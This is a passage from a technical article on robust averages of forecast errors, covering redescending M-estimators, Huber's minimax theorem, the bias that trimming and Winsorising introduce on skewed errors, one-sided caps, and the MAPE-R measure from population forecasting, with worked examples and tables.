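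Wu lists the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, as another successful measure of scale. It is positive for the spare part, but it also becomes zero if the equal errors fill the middle half of the data. It tolerates only about a quarter of the values being bad, while the MAD tolerates half. Alternatively, the evaluator can fix the cap in advance in units meaningful to the business. A scale that is tiny but not zero is harder to notice, because the calculation runs normally and returns something close to the median.

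### Estimators that ignore distant values

Huber's estimator limits the influence of a distant value but never removes it. The 144 has exactly as much influence on the centre as a value of 12 does. Redescending M-estimators let the influence fall back to zero as the distance grows.

Tukey's bisquare gives a value at distance *u* from the estimate the weight (1 − (*u*/*k*)²)² up to a distance *k* and no weight beyond it. Koller and Mächler (2024), in *Definitions of ψ-Functions Available in Robustbase*, set *k* at 4.685 times the scale for 95% efficiency on normal data. Hampel's version has three constants. A value's pull on the estimate rises up to the first distance, stays constant to the second and falls linearly to zero at the third. Koller and Mächler's settings for 95% efficiency work out at about 1.35, 3.16 and 7.21 times the scale. David Andrews proposed a single wave of the sine function,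 which needs only one constant but, as Wu notes, has to fall as fast as it rises. Hampel's function usually falls more slowly than it rises.

For the ten APEs, the bisquare gives zero weight to any error more than 17.4 from the centre. This excludes the 144, and the estimate is 6.14. Hampel's version gives 6.13. Both estimates are slightly below 6.22, the mean of the other nine errors, because both methods also reduce the weight of the 12.

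The result resembles deleting outliers by hand, except that the weights decline gradually and everyone applies the same rule. Wu cites a 1977 comparison by Relles and Rogers, in which several statisticians estimated the centre of data containing outliers. The statisticians avoided disastrous estimates, but the better M-estimators did better than they did. That result is encouraging if the outliers are mistakes in the data, but not if they are real forecast errors, such as the one on the airport's storm day.

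Redescending estimators can also have several solutions, because their penalties level off and so are not convex. Suppose a method has APEs of 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 in ordinary months and 58, 60, 60 and 62 in months with a sales promotion. The median is 6.5, the scaled MAD is 2.97 and the bisquare gives no weight to values more than 13.9 from the centre. Its equation then has a solution at 5.5, where only the ordinary months have weight, and another at 60, where only the promotion months do. Every number from about 21 to 44 also solves it, since no error is close enough to have any weight. The mean, 27.3, is in this range, so reweighting that starts from the mean stops at once with all weights at zero. Starting from the median leads to 5.5. Huber's estimator has a single solution, 8.2, which lies between the two groups but much nearer to the ordinary months.

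The usual precaution is to start from a resistant estimate such as the median. Fox and Weisberg also recommend a resistant start for regression, where the choice can matter even more. Wu generated 30 points along a line with a slope of 1 and added a separate cluster of 20. A redescending estimator gave a slope of −0.43 when started from the least-squares line and 1.00 when started from a resistant line. Wu argues that several solutions can reveal several features of the data, which no single summary would describe well. For the promotion example, the sensible response is to report the two kinds of month separately.

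### The minimax theorem and its assumption

In 1964, Huber proved that the shape of his penalty is the best possible choice for a particular problem. Suppose that a share 1 − ε of the data comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a known share ε comes from an unknown distribution that is symmetric about the same centre. Among all estimators that shift by a constant when every data value shifts by that constant, the Huber estimator with the right cap *k* has the smallest maximum large-sample variance over all possible choices of the unknown distribution.

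The right cap solves

2Φ(*k*) − 1 + 2φ(*k*)/*k* = 1/(1 − ε)

where φ is the normal density and Φ(*k*) is the share of a normal population below *k*. Solving it for several values of ε gives:

| Contaminated share ε | Best cap *k* | Maximum variance × *n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.95 | 1.07 |
| 5% | 1.40 | 1.26 |
| 10% | 1.14 | 1.49 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 2.05 |

The mean's maximum variance is infinite in every row. The customary cap of 1.345 is best for contamination of about 5.8%, where its maximum variance is 1.29.

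Contamination is worst when all its values lie beyond the cap, where each adds *k*² to the average of ψ², however far out it is, and none adds to the share within the cap. Raising the cap increases the damage from each bad value, while lowering it loses information from the good ones, and the equation for *k* balances these two effects. The proof uses a worst-case population that is normal between −*k* and *k* and has Laplace-like tails outside. Huber's estimator is the maximum-likelihood estimate for that population, so no competitor can have a lower variance there. Since its own variance is no higher for any other permitted contamination, no competitor can have a lower maximum variance.

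This result requires symmetry, an assumption that *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (2015) states explicitly. Symmetric contamination increases the variance of the estimate without biasing it, so variance is the only thing to minimise. Contamination on one side also causes bias, which does not shrink as the sample grows.

To show the consequences, Fraiman and colleagues simulated 10,000 normal samples for each setting, placed the contaminated values 4 standard deviations above the centre, and computed 95% confidence intervals from the Huber estimate with a constant of 1.345. The table shows how often the intervals contained the true centre.

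| Contaminated share | *n* = 20 | *n* = 50 | *n* = 100 | *n* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 92% | 88% | 82% |
| 10% | 91% | 84% | 67% | 39% |
| 20% | 82% | 45% | 8% | 0% |

The intervals became less likely to cover the true value as the sample size grew. With 10% contamination, the estimate settles about 0.2 standard deviations too high. At *n* = 20 the interval extends about 0.5 to each side, which is usually enough to cover this error, but at *n* = 200 it extends less than 0.18, which is smaller than the error.

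Fraiman and colleagues then looked for the estimator with the shortest intervals that remain valid under one-sided contamination. The optimal ψ had almost the same shape as Huber's but a much lower cap. For 95% intervals and 10% contamination, the best cap is 0.53 standard deviations with 100 observations and 0.34 with 500. As the sample grows, bias matters more relative to variance, so the best estimator moves towards the median, which Huber had already shown to have the smallest maximum bias.

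Bad APEs nearly always lie on the upper side, so this simulation is closer to the evaluator's situation than the theorem is. The simulation is still idealised, because its good values were symmetric. Jaeckel (1971), in *Robust Estimates of Location*, observed that theoretical work usually assumes a symmetric population and takes its centre of symmetry as the target. A population of APEs has no such centre, even when it contains no bad values.

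## Why skewed errors bias the result

The argument against robust averages of forecast errors has four premises:

1. Every sample average has a target in the population.
2. In a symmetric population, the mean, the median, the Huber estimate and any mean trimmed or Winsorised equally at both ends share one target, the centre of symmetry.
3. In a skewed population, their targets generally differ.
4. Absolute errors and absolute percentage errors are nearly always skewed to the right.

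A trimmed, Winsorised or Huber average of absolute errors estimates a quantity other than the mean absolute error, usually a smaller one. More data doesn't help, because each average converges to the quantity it estimates. Davydenko and Fildes object to trimmed and Winsorised MAPEs for this reason. Mathieu (2021), in *Concentration study of M-estimators using the influence function*, makes the same point about M-estimators, which estimate a central tendency rather than the mean if the population is skewed and nothing limits the bias.

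Premises 2 and 3 are easiest to see for Winsorising. Chao, Hu and Huang (2026) split its bias into two parts in *Separate versus Pooled Winsorization in Difference-in-Differences*. Raising the low values increases the mean, and lowering the high values reduces it. In a symmetric population, the two effects cancel. In the ten APEs, raising the 2 to 3 adds 0.1 to the mean and lowering the 144 to 12 subtracts 13.2, so the mean falls from 20 to 6.9.

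The ordinary sample mean has no such bias, however skewed the errors are, provided the population mean exists. The complaint that a MAPE overstates the typical error is therefore about the choice to estimate the mean. Skewness can still make the sample mean unstable. Davydenko and Fildes note that it can take a very large sample before the most likely value of the sample mean is close to the population mean.

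### How far apart the targets are

The size of the bias depends on the population. The table gives the targets for three right-skewed populations, with 10% of values trimmed or Winsorised at each end listed. The half-normal population consists of the absolute values of normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The exponential has a mean of 1 and a longer tail. The lognormal has the longest tail, and the logarithms of its values are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

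| Average | Half-normal | Exponential | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.798 | 1.000 | 1.649 |
| Winsorised, both ends | 0.762 | 0.905 | 1.377 |
| Winsorised, top only | 0.756 | 0.900 | 1.367 |
| Huber, constant 1.345 | 0.744 | 0.834 | 1.199 |
| Trimmed, both ends | 0.732 | 0.831 | 1.236 |
| Trimmed, top only | 0.657 | 0.744 | 1.119 |
| Median | 0.674 | 0.693 | 1.000 |

In the exponential case, for example, a tenth of the population lies below 0.105 and a tenth above 2.303. The values in between contribute 0.665 to the population mean of 1.

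- Trimming divides that contribution by the share kept: 0.665/0.8 = 0.831.
- Winsorising adds a tenth of each limit instead: 0.665 + 0.011 + 0.230 = 0.905.
- Trimming only the top keeps the lowest tenth as well, which contributes 0.005. The result is 0.670/0.9 = 0.744.
- Winsorising only the top gives 0.670 + 0.230 = 0.900.
- For Huber's estimator, the MAD is 0.481, so the cap is 1.345 × 1.4826 × 0.481 = 0.96. No value lies that far below the centre, so only the upper tail is affected. The centre *t* must equal the mean of the population after capping at *t* + 0.96, which is 1 − e^−(*t* + 0.96). The solution is 0.834.

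Trimming at both ends understates the mean by 8% in the half-normal population, 17% in the exponential and 25% in the lognormal. Winsorising understates it less because it replaces large errors with the limit instead of removing them. Taking the absolute values of symmetric errors is enough to create the bias, as in the half-normal case.

Huber's estimator falls below the trimmed mean in the lognormal population because its cap depends on the MAD, which reflects only the values crowded near the median. The upper limit is 2.39, and 19% of lognormal values exceed it. On normal data, the same constant caps only about 9% of values at each end.

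### A bias that changes with the sample size

A fixed trim percentage does not even give a fixed bias. With rounding down, a 10% trim drops nothing from nine errors and two values from ten. If the errors are exponential with a mean of 1, the expected result falls from 1.000 to 0.871. (On average, the largest of ten such errors is 2.93 and the smallest 0.10. The other eight add up to 6.97, and a division by 8 gives 0.871.)

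| Number of errors | Values dropped | Expected 10% trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.871 |
| 19 | 2 | 0.906 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.853 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.836 |
| Very large | 20% | 0.831 |

A company that reports a trimmed error after nine months and again after ten would expect the error to fall by 13%, even though the forecasting method hasn't changed. Products with short histories would look harder to forecast than products with long ones. Davydenko and Fildes warn that trimmed results are therefore hard to compare between samples of different sizes, even at the same trim level. Fractional weights would remove the jumps but not the dependence on sample size.

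### Bias against variance

An unbiased average can still be a poor estimate if it varies too much from sample to sample. The usual way to weigh bias against variance is the mean squared error of the average itself, which equals its squared bias plus its variance. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) shows that lowering a cap increases the bias and reduces the variance.

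*Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* notes that capping a symmetric variable at equal distances above and below its true mean lowers the variance without introducing bias. An evaluator can't set the caps this way in practice, because the true mean is the unknown quantity they are trying to estimate.

For the lognormal population, a single value has a variance of 4.67, so the mean of *n* values has a mean squared error of 4.67/*n*. The 10% Winsorised mean has a bias of −0.272, which adds 0.074 to its mean squared error at every sample size. Once *n* exceeds about 63, 4.67/*n* is below 0.074, so the plain mean would have the smaller mean squared error even if the Winsorised mean had no variance. Because the Winsorised mean has a large-sample variance of about 2.49/*n*, the crossover is actually at roughly 30. For the 10% trimmed mean, which has a larger bias of −0.413, the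 corresponding sample sizes are 27 and 17.

The next table gives the root mean squared error of each average, which is roughly how far the average tends to lie from the population mean of 1.649. The figures for the two robust averages come from large-sample formulas.

| Number of errors | Mean | 10% Winsorised | 10% trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
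| 100 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

Winsorising helps a little when there are 20 forecast errors to average, but hurts when there are 50. With 1,000, nearly all the remaining inaccuracy in both robust averages is bias. An evaluation over many products and months can easily include thousands of forecast errors, so the usual argument for robust averages, that they are more stable, is weakest in the largest studies.

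### Adding false values

In that comparison, every recorded error was correct. Suppose instead that a small share of the records falsely show an error of 100. The correct answer is still 1.65, and the table gives the value each average approaches in large samples.

| Share of false records | Mean | 10% Winsorised | 10% trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.65 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 1% | 2.63 | 1.42 | 1.26 |
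| 5% | 6.57 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| 9% | 10.50 | 2.35 | 1.67 |

If 1% of the records are false, the mean is already the worst of the three averages. Skewness biases the robust averages downward, and false records bias them upward. These biases nearly cancel for the Winsorised mean when 5% of the records are false, and for the trimmed mean when 9% are. Both cancellations are coincidental, and an evaluator who doesn't know the share of false records can't plan for them.

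The comparison also depends on how wrong the false records are. If someone accidentally multiplied 1% of the errors by ten, the mean would be 0.15 too high, while the Winsorised mean would be at least 0.23 too low. With 1% of records false, the false values have to average about 25, or 15 times the true mean, before the mean is more biased than the Winsorised mean.

### One-sided caps for large but true values

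Survey statisticians face a related problem. A sample of businesses may include one giant firm, whose sales figure is correct but makes the estimated average far too high. Dalén (1987), in *Practical estimators of a population total*, argues that "outlier" is the wrong word for such a value, because it comes from the same population as the rest. The aim is still to estimate the population mean, and capping such values helps only if it reduces the variance by more than it increases the squared bias.

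In 1966 D. T. Searls proposed replacing every value above a cap *R* with *R* and choosing the *R* that minimises the mean squared error. To calculate this cap, let *m* be the population mean after capping, *B* the amount by which capping lowers the mean, and *q* the share of values above *R*.

1. Raising the cap by a tiny amount *d* raises the capped mean by *qd*, so the squared bias falls by 2*Bqd*.
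2. The variance of a single capped value rises by 2*q*(*R* − *m*)*d*, and the variance of the average rises by that amount divided by *n*.
3. At the best cap the two changes are equal, so *R* − *m* = *nB*.

For the lognormal population, this equation gives:

| Number of errors | Best cap | Expected number above the cap | Bias | Mean squared error relative to the mean's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9 | 0.9 | −0.25 | 42% |
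| 100 | 8.6 | 1.6 | −0.07 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 17.2 | 2.2 | −0.02 | 89% |

Hurtubise and Rivest (1995), in *On Searls' winsorized mean for skewed populations*, found that for most skewed distributions the best cap changes about one value per sample on average. The equation suggests why, since it implies that the expected number of values above the cap equals *R* − *m* divided by their average excess over *R*. In a long tail, values above a high cap tend to exceed it by an amount comparable to the cap itself, so the ratio is not far from one. By comparison, Winsorising the top 10% changes 10 errors in a sample of 100 and 100 in a sample of 1,000.

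To use the equation, the evaluator needs to know the shape of the tail, which is hard to judge from a small sample. But in Dalén's calculations for lognormal populations, missing the best cap by a factor of two or three often made little difference. For ten errors, doubling the table's cap from 3.9 to 7.8 still gives a mean squared error 42% below that of the plain mean. A badly chosen cap can be worse than none, however, and Dalén found this risk greatest in large samples and in populations with little skewness. Applying the ten-error cap of 3.9 to 1,000 errors would give a mean squared error 14 times that of the plain mean.

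Dalén also estimated the bias from data, using a Swedish survey of trade in services. The estimates from single years differed widely because they depended on a few large values, so Dalén averaged them over five years. A company that evaluates its forecasts every year could set a cap in the same way. Favre Martinoz, Haziza and Beaumont instead choose the cap that minimises the largest estimated bias associated with any one sampled unit.

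### Caps that loosen as the sample grows

Searls's solution raises the cap as the sample size grows, so the bias shrinks. Later work on robust mean estimation applies the same principle to Huber's estimator and to two-sided limits.

Fan, Li and Wang (2014), in *Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Mean Regression*, let the threshold of the Huber loss increase with the number of observations. If the errors have a finite variance, their upper bound on the bias is proportional to one over the threshold. If the errors also have a finite fourth moment (the average of their fourth powers), the bound is proportional to one over the cube of the threshold, so doubling the threshold divides it by eight. If the threshold grows too fast, the estimator loses its resistance to extreme errors. Symmetric errors cause no bias, and Fan and colleagues recommend a low threshold for them.

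For limits based on rank, the share of values that they affect has to shrink. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, use half of the data to set the limits and average the other half after capping. With *N* values in each half, a share η of false values and an accepted failure probability δ, the share capped at each end is

8η + 12 ln(4/δ)/*N*

With δ = 5% and no false errors, this comes to 5.3% per end for 2,000 errors and 0.5% for 20,000. For 200 errors it would be 53%, which is impossible, so the rule is mainly of theoretical interest for small evaluations. *Winsorized mean estimation with heavy tails and adversarial contamination* (Kock and Preinerstorfer, 2025) derives error limits for a version that doesn't split the sample and caps far fewer values.

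*Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* gives a simpler rule for trimming. The number of values dropped from each end is the number that could be false, plus ln(4/δ) rounded up. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the added term is five, whatever the sample size. For lognormal errors, dropping five from each end estimates a value of about 1.57 with 1,000 errors and 1.63 with 10,000, while a 10% trim stays near 1.24.

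These rules protect against rare, very inaccurate estimates but don't necessarily improve the typical one. With 1,000 clean lognormal errors, dropping the five largest and five smallest creates a bias of about 0.08, already more than the mean's standard error of 0.07. The advantage of the robust estimators is that they guarantee a smaller margin of error when an evaluator knows only that the variance is finite. If δ is the allowed probability of exceeding the margin, the guaranteed margin grows with 1/√δ for the plain mean and with √ln(2/δ) for the robust estimators. At 99.9% certainty (δ = 0.001), these are about 32 and 2.8, leaving out constant factors. An evaluator who trims for this reason should trim much less than the customary 5 or 10% when the sample is large.

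### Comparing two methods

Evaluators often care more about which method has the smaller average error than about how large that error is, and some of the bias cancels in this comparison. If method B's absolute errors have the same distribution as method A's but are all 20% larger, every average in the first table of this section is also 20% larger for B. The ratio of the two averages is then correct, even though both are too low. The difference between them is still too small. For exponential errors with means of 1 and 1.2, the Winsorised means differ by 0.18 instead of 0.20.

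The cancellation fails if the error distributions have different shapes, because trimming systematically favours the method with the longer tail. Suppose A's errors are exponential with a mean of 1 and B's are lognormal with the same log-standard deviation as before, rescaled to a mean of 1.1. The 10% trimmed means are 0.83 for A and 0.82 for B, so B ranks first although its mean error is 10% higher.

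Another choice is whether to set one limit for both methods or a separate limit for each. If two methods have exponential errors with means of 1 and 2, Winsorising the top 10% with separate limits gives averages of 0.90 and 1.80, which preserves the ratio of 2. A single limit from the pooled errors is 3.53, and it caps the less accurate method's errors much more often. The averages become 0.97 and 1.66, a ratio of 1.71. A pooled limit therefore tends to shrink the gap between methods, but separate limits can hide a large miss that only one method made.

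Chao and colleagues show how much this can matter in a study of investment advisers. The study compared the change in customer complaints at firms that moved from federal to state supervision with the change at other firms. Without Winsorising, the estimated effect was 0.137 complaints per 100 advisers, with a standard error of 0.100. Winsorising 1% at each end gave 0.055 with pooled limits and 0.047 with separate limits, both with standard errors of about 0.025. Only the estimate with pooled limits was statistically significant at the 5% level. Chao and colleagues point out that these differences don't show which estimate is closest to the truth.

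### A reversed ranking

Suppose method A misses by 4 units ten times, while method B misses by 2 units nine times and by 30 once.

| Average | Method A | Method B | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 4.8 | A |
| 10% trimmed | 4 | 2 | B |
| 10% Winsorised | 4 | 2 | B |
| Median | 4 | 2 | B |

If the error of 30 is real and each unit of error matters equally, A is better, with a total error of 40 units against B's 48. If someone typed 30 instead of 3, B's true mean is 2.1 and B is clearly better. An evaluator who thinks the 30 is real with probability *p* should expect a mean of 2.1 + 2.7*p* for B, which exceeds A's mean of 4 only if *p* is above about 70%.

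No formula can compute that probability from the ten numbers alone. Lugosi and Mendelson prove a general version of this by imagining an adversary who lowers every value above some limit to that limit. The altered sample looks exactly like an unaltered sample from a population whose values never exceed the limit, so no estimator can determine which of the two population means is the right one. The evaluator needs evidence from outside the data, such as invoices or stock records.

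Even if the 30 is a genuine error, we still don't know how often B misses by that much. If B misses by 30 in a share *q* of cases and by 2 otherwise, its long-run mean error is 2 + 28*q*, which exceeds 4 when *q* is above 1 in 14, or about 7%. If the true rate were 5%, B would be better in the long run, but 40% of samples of ten would contain at least one such miss and make B look worse on the mean. The trimmed mean can wrongly favour B. For any rate between 7 and 10%, A has the lower mean error, but B's 10% trimmed mean stays at 2 in large samples, so more data would not correct the ranking.

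### Signed errors in analysts' earnings forecasts

Signed errors can also be skewed. Evaluators average them to check whether forecasts are systematically too high or too low, and when the errors are skewed, the choice of average can change the sign of the estimated bias as well as its size.

Financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings are the best-documented case. With errors measured as actual earnings minus the forecast, a negative error means that the analyst was too optimistic. Abarbanell and Lehavy (2003) describe two asymmetries in these errors. Extreme negative errors are more common and larger than extreme positive ones, and small positive errors are more common than small negative ones. Ten invented errors, in cents per share, have both features:

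−50, −12, −2, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3

| Average | Result | Apparent tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −5.6 | Optimistic |
| 10% Winsorised | −1.9 | Optimistic |
| 10% trimmed | −1.1 | Optimistic |
| 20% trimmed | +0.2 | Slightly pessimistic |
| Median | +0.5 | Slightly pessimistic |

The mean depends mostly on the two large shortfalls, and the median on the cluster of small positive errors. Abarbanell and Lehavy conclude that the two asymmetries, though fairly small, can exaggerate or obscure the evidence of analyst bias. They also conclude that researchers' findings were inconsistent partly because they weighted these observations differently. A researcher who removes outliers as routine data cleaning may therefore unknowingly determine whether the study finds bias.

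The causes of the two asymmetries matter for choosing between the averages. In *Are Analyst Forecast Errors Really Kinky?*, Barth, Landsman and colleagues (2024) attribute about 66% of the excess of small positive errors to strategic behaviour by analysts. Earlier work had mostly blamed managers for adjusting reported earnings. If the paper is right, the middle of the distribution partly reflects analysts setting forecasts that companies can narrowly beat, and a median near zero would be weak evidence that analysts forecast honestly.

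An optimistic mean error does not prove that an analyst forecast badly. *Are analysts' loss functions asymmetric?* (2012) describes an explanation in which analysts try to minimise their mean absolute error, so that their best forecasts can appear biased if earnings are skewed. An analyst with this aim forecasts the median. If occasional collapses pull mean earnings below the median, the average signed error is negative even when the forecast is the best possible for that aim.

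### Is the mean the right target?

Calling a trimmed mean biased assumes it should estimate the population mean. Bickel and Lehmann (1975), in *Descriptive Statistics for Nonparametric Models II. Location*, treat the population's trimmed mean as a measure of location in its own right. For exponential errors with mean 1, trimmed by 10% at each end, it is 0.831, and the sample trimmed mean estimates that number with little bias in large samples. They compared three broad classes of such measures. Only trimmed means and some other weighted averages of quantiles were both robust and guaranteed to have estimators that are highly efficient relative to the mean, whatever the underlying distribution.

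The median may be more useful than the mean to someone who wants to know how large an error to expect on an ordinary day, but the mean has two properties that matter in business. Multiplied by the number of forecasts, it gives the total error, which determines what a company pays if costs are proportional to errors. The overall mean can also be calculated from subgroup means by weighting each by its number of forecasts. Suppose 18 forecasts for ordinary products each miss by 1 unit and two for a speciality line each miss by 31. The subgroup means are 1 and 31, and their weighted average is the overall mean of 4. The 10% trimmed means of the subgroups are also 1 and 31, but the trimmed mean of all 20 errors is only 1, because trimming removes both errors from the speciality line.

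Mathieu observes that the mean is not an arbitrary target in statistical learning, where algorithms choose models by their average loss. An evaluator who prefers another target should name it and state the trim level or cap, because most readers will otherwise take "average error" to refer to the mean.

### When the mean percentage error is infinite

The objection about bias does not apply if the population has no finite mean. This can happen with percentage errors when actual values can be arbitrarily close to zero.

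Suppose the actual value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and the forecast is always 50. The APE is above 400% when the actual value is below 10, above 4,900% when it is below 1, and above 49,900% when it is below 0.1. Each step makes the case ten times rarer and the error roughly ten times larger, so the contributions to the mean don't fade:

| Range of actual values | Contribution to the mean APE |
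|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 106 percentage points |
| 0.1 to 1 | 114 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 115 |
| Each further tenfold step | 115 |

The total is infinite. Any sample still has a finite MAPE, but there is no finite population value for it to estimate, and its typical value rises by about 115 percentage points with each tenfold increase in sample size.

The robust averages have finite targets of 96% for the 10% Winsorised mean, 69% for the 10% trimmed mean and 41% for the median. They can't be called biased estimates of the mean, because there is no finite mean to estimate. But the largest target is more than twice the smallest, so the evaluator's choice of average largely determines the reported accuracy. The mean is finite for products sold in whole units, since the smallest positive actual value is 1. The forecast in this example has an ordinary mean absolute error of 25 units. Only the division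 by the actual value makes the mean infinite, and an evaluator can avoid this by dividing by something else or not dividing at all.

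## Resistant versions of the MAPE

Much of the work on making the MAPE resistant comes from population forecasting. Demographers forecast the population of many counties or states, compare the forecasts with the next census and average the absolute percentage errors across areas. Tayman and Swanson (1999), in *On the validity of MAPE as a measure of population forecast accuracy*, argued that this average is not valid because it overstates the error in the forecasts. Validity is one of five criteria that the US National Research Council set in 1980 for summaries of error. The MAPE does better on the other four: reliability, ease of interpretation, clarity of presentation and support for statistical evaluation.

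The argument starts from the fact that errors are skewed, so a few areas with very large errors pull the mean above the error of most areas. Nobody disputes this. The disagreement is about whether a summary should describe most areas, because the MAPE overstates the error only if the target is something other than the population mean, in practice the median.

Tayman and Swanson used a sample of county forecasts to compare the MAPE with the symmetric MAPE (SMAPE), which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value, and with a group of M-estimators. The M-estimators overstated the error less than the MAPE or the SMAPE did, and Tayman and Swanson recommended adding them to the usual measures. *Evaluating Forecast Error in State Population Projections Using Census 2000 Counts* (2002), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that Tukey's bisquare did well in this test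 and that the ratio of the MAPE to the median was used as a sign of overstatement. A resistant M-estimator is almost certain to do well by that measure, because it is designed to stay near the bulk of the data.

But M-estimators are harder to interpret than the MAPE. Most people understand "the average county was off by 6%", but few would follow an explanation of caps, scales and repeated reweighting. Tayman and Swanson therefore also suggested transforming the errors to remove their skewness.

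### How MAPE-R works

Tayman et al. (1999), in *In search of the ideal measure of accuracy for subnational demographic forecasts*, developed this idea into the rescaled MAPE, or MAPE-R. Swanson, Tayman and Bryan (2011), in *MAPE-R*, describe its current form, which works as follows for APEs written as *x*:

1. Divide the largest APE by the smallest. If the ratio is below 2, a transformation is probably unnecessary. Otherwise, test the APEs for skewness, especially if the ratio exceeds 20.
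2. If they are skewed, transform each one into *y* = (*x*^λ − λ)/λ, or into ln *x* if λ = 0. This is a modified Box-Cox transformation, named after the statisticians George Box and David Cox.
3. Choose the exponent λ, between −2 and 2, that maximises −(*n*/2) ln(variance of *y*) + (λ − 1) Σ ln *x*.
4. Average the transformed errors. The result is the MAPE-T.
5. Convert it back to a percentage: MAPE-R = [λ(MAPE-T + 1)]^(1/λ).

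The first term in step 3 favours transformed errors that lie close together. On its own it would favour any exponent that shrinks all the numbers, and the second term corrects for that. The chosen exponent makes the transformed errors look most like a normal sample, which usually also makes them nearly symmetric.

For the ten APEs, the ratio in step 1 is 72. A search in increments of 0.1, which the Census Bureau's working paper also uses, selects λ = −0.5. The MAPE-T is −1.815, which cannot be read as a percentage. Step 5 converts it to (−0.5 × −0.815)^(−2), or 6.0%.

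Putting the formula for *y* into step 5 removes most of the complexity. Adding 1 to the MAPE-T and multiplying by λ leaves the mean of *x*^λ, so

MAPE-R = (mean of *x*^λ)^(1/λ)

Coleman and Swanson (2007), in *On MAPE-R as a measure of cross-sectional estimation and forecast accuracy*, derived this formula and identified MAPE-R as a power mean. The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means belong to the same family. For the ten APEs:

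| Exponent | Power mean |
|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean, the MAPE) | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 11.4% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 7.6% |
| −0.5 (MAPE-R) | 6.0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 5.2% |

A power mean with an exponent below 1 is always lower than the arithmetic mean, unless all the errors are the same, in which case the two are equal. For example, with an exponent of 0.5, errors of 0 and 16 have an average square root of 2 and so a power mean of 4, compared with an arithmetic mean of 8. The search selects exponents below 1 for right-skewed errors, so MAPE-R is then lower than the MAPE regardless of which measure describes the forecasts better.

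Coleman and Swanson also found that MAPE-R estimates the population median of the APEs. If the transformed errors are symmetric, their mean and median coincide. Converting back to percentages keeps the errors in the same order, so the median of the transformed errors becomes the median of the APEs. In simulations, MAPE-R estimated the population median far more efficiently than the sample median did. If the errors are lognormal and the exponent is known to be zero, for instance, MAPE-R needs only 64% as many observations as the sample median for the same precision.

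The main weakness of MAPE-R is that its exponent depends on the data. Coleman and Swanson warn that the Box-Cox transformation is unstable. A method can therefore get a better score when its worst forecast gets worse. If the largest of the ten APEs is 14 instead of 144, the search selects an exponent of 0.3 and MAPE-R is 6.3%. Raising that error to 144 changes the exponent to −0.5 and lowers MAPE-R to 6.0%.

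Very small errors also cause problems. With an exponent of zero, replacing the APE of 2 with 0.01 cuts the average from 7.6 to 4.5. A perfect forecast has an error of zero, whose logarithm is infinite, so the search in step 3 fails. *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error* points out that measures based on the geometric mean must exclude zero errors. Excluding them discards a method's best forecasts.

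### The test on US counties

Swanson and colleagues tested MAPE-R on 2,481 US counties, 79% of the total. They forecast each county's population in 2000 from its growth between 1970 and 1990, using five simple extrapolation methods. They dropped the highest and lowest of the five forecasts, averaged the other three and compared the result with the 2000 census.

The MAPE was 6.21%, which was 1.40 times the median APE. The search selected an exponent of 0.272, and MAPE-R was 4.42%, or 0.98 times the median. Swanson and colleagues then repeated the calculation by state. Six of the 48 states had too few counties for the skewness test, and seven others showed no clear need for a transformation. In the remaining 35, MAPE-R was lower than the MAPE by an average of 26% (range 9.2% to 60.6%). The average ratio to the median APE was 1.32 for the MAPE and 0.98 for MAPE-R.

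These results confirm that the transformation works, because it removed nearly all the skewness and brought MAPE-R close to the median. They don't establish that 4.42% is a more accurate summary than 6.21%, because the test compared both averages with the median, which is what MAPE-R estimates. MAPE-R was also lower in all 35 states, but this isn't evidence of accuracy, since the formula guarantees it for exponents below 1.

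Separate exponents also complicate comparisons between states. The exponent was 0.361 for Washington and 0.110 for Pennsylvania. Washington's MAPE was 2.2 times Pennsylvania's (7.38% against 3.36%), and its MAPE-R was 3.1 times Pennsylvania's (6.32% against 2.04%). Part of the increase in the ratio comes from using a different kind of average in each state. Swanson and colleagues left open whether a single exponent for all counties would change the state results.

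The ratio in step 1 can depend on one accurate forecast. In New Jersey, it was above 20, but leaving out a single county with an error below 1.5% reduced it to 4. The skewness test did not indicate a need for a transformation there.

### Can MAPE-R change a ranking?

It did in the Census Bureau's working paper, which evaluated three projections of the April 2000 population of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Series A, which the Bureau preferred, projected migration between states with a time-series model, and Series B used expected changes in employment. The third, a benchmark, extended each state's growth from 1990 to 1995.

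| Projection | MAPE | MAPE ÷ median | MAPE-R | Largest APE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 2.63% | 1.13 | 2.24% | 8.38% |
| Series B | 2.44% | 1.24 | 2.06% | 7.53% |
| Simple extrapolation | 2.54% | 1.38 | 2.00% | 11.44% |

Series B had the lowest MAPE, but simple extrapolation had the lowest MAPE-R. Extrapolation did worse than both Bureau series in the District of Columbia, Nevada and Arizona, where all three projections had large errors, and MAPE-R gives large errors less weight. (The paper predates Coleman and Swanson's formula and used a regression to convert the MAPE-T back to percentages. Applying the formula to its published MAPE-T values gives 2.18%, 1.99% and 1.90%, in the same order.) The gap between Series B and extrapolation is small, and the paper treats them as equally accurate. Still, the choice of average affects whether the Bureau's much more detailed method seems worth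 the effort.

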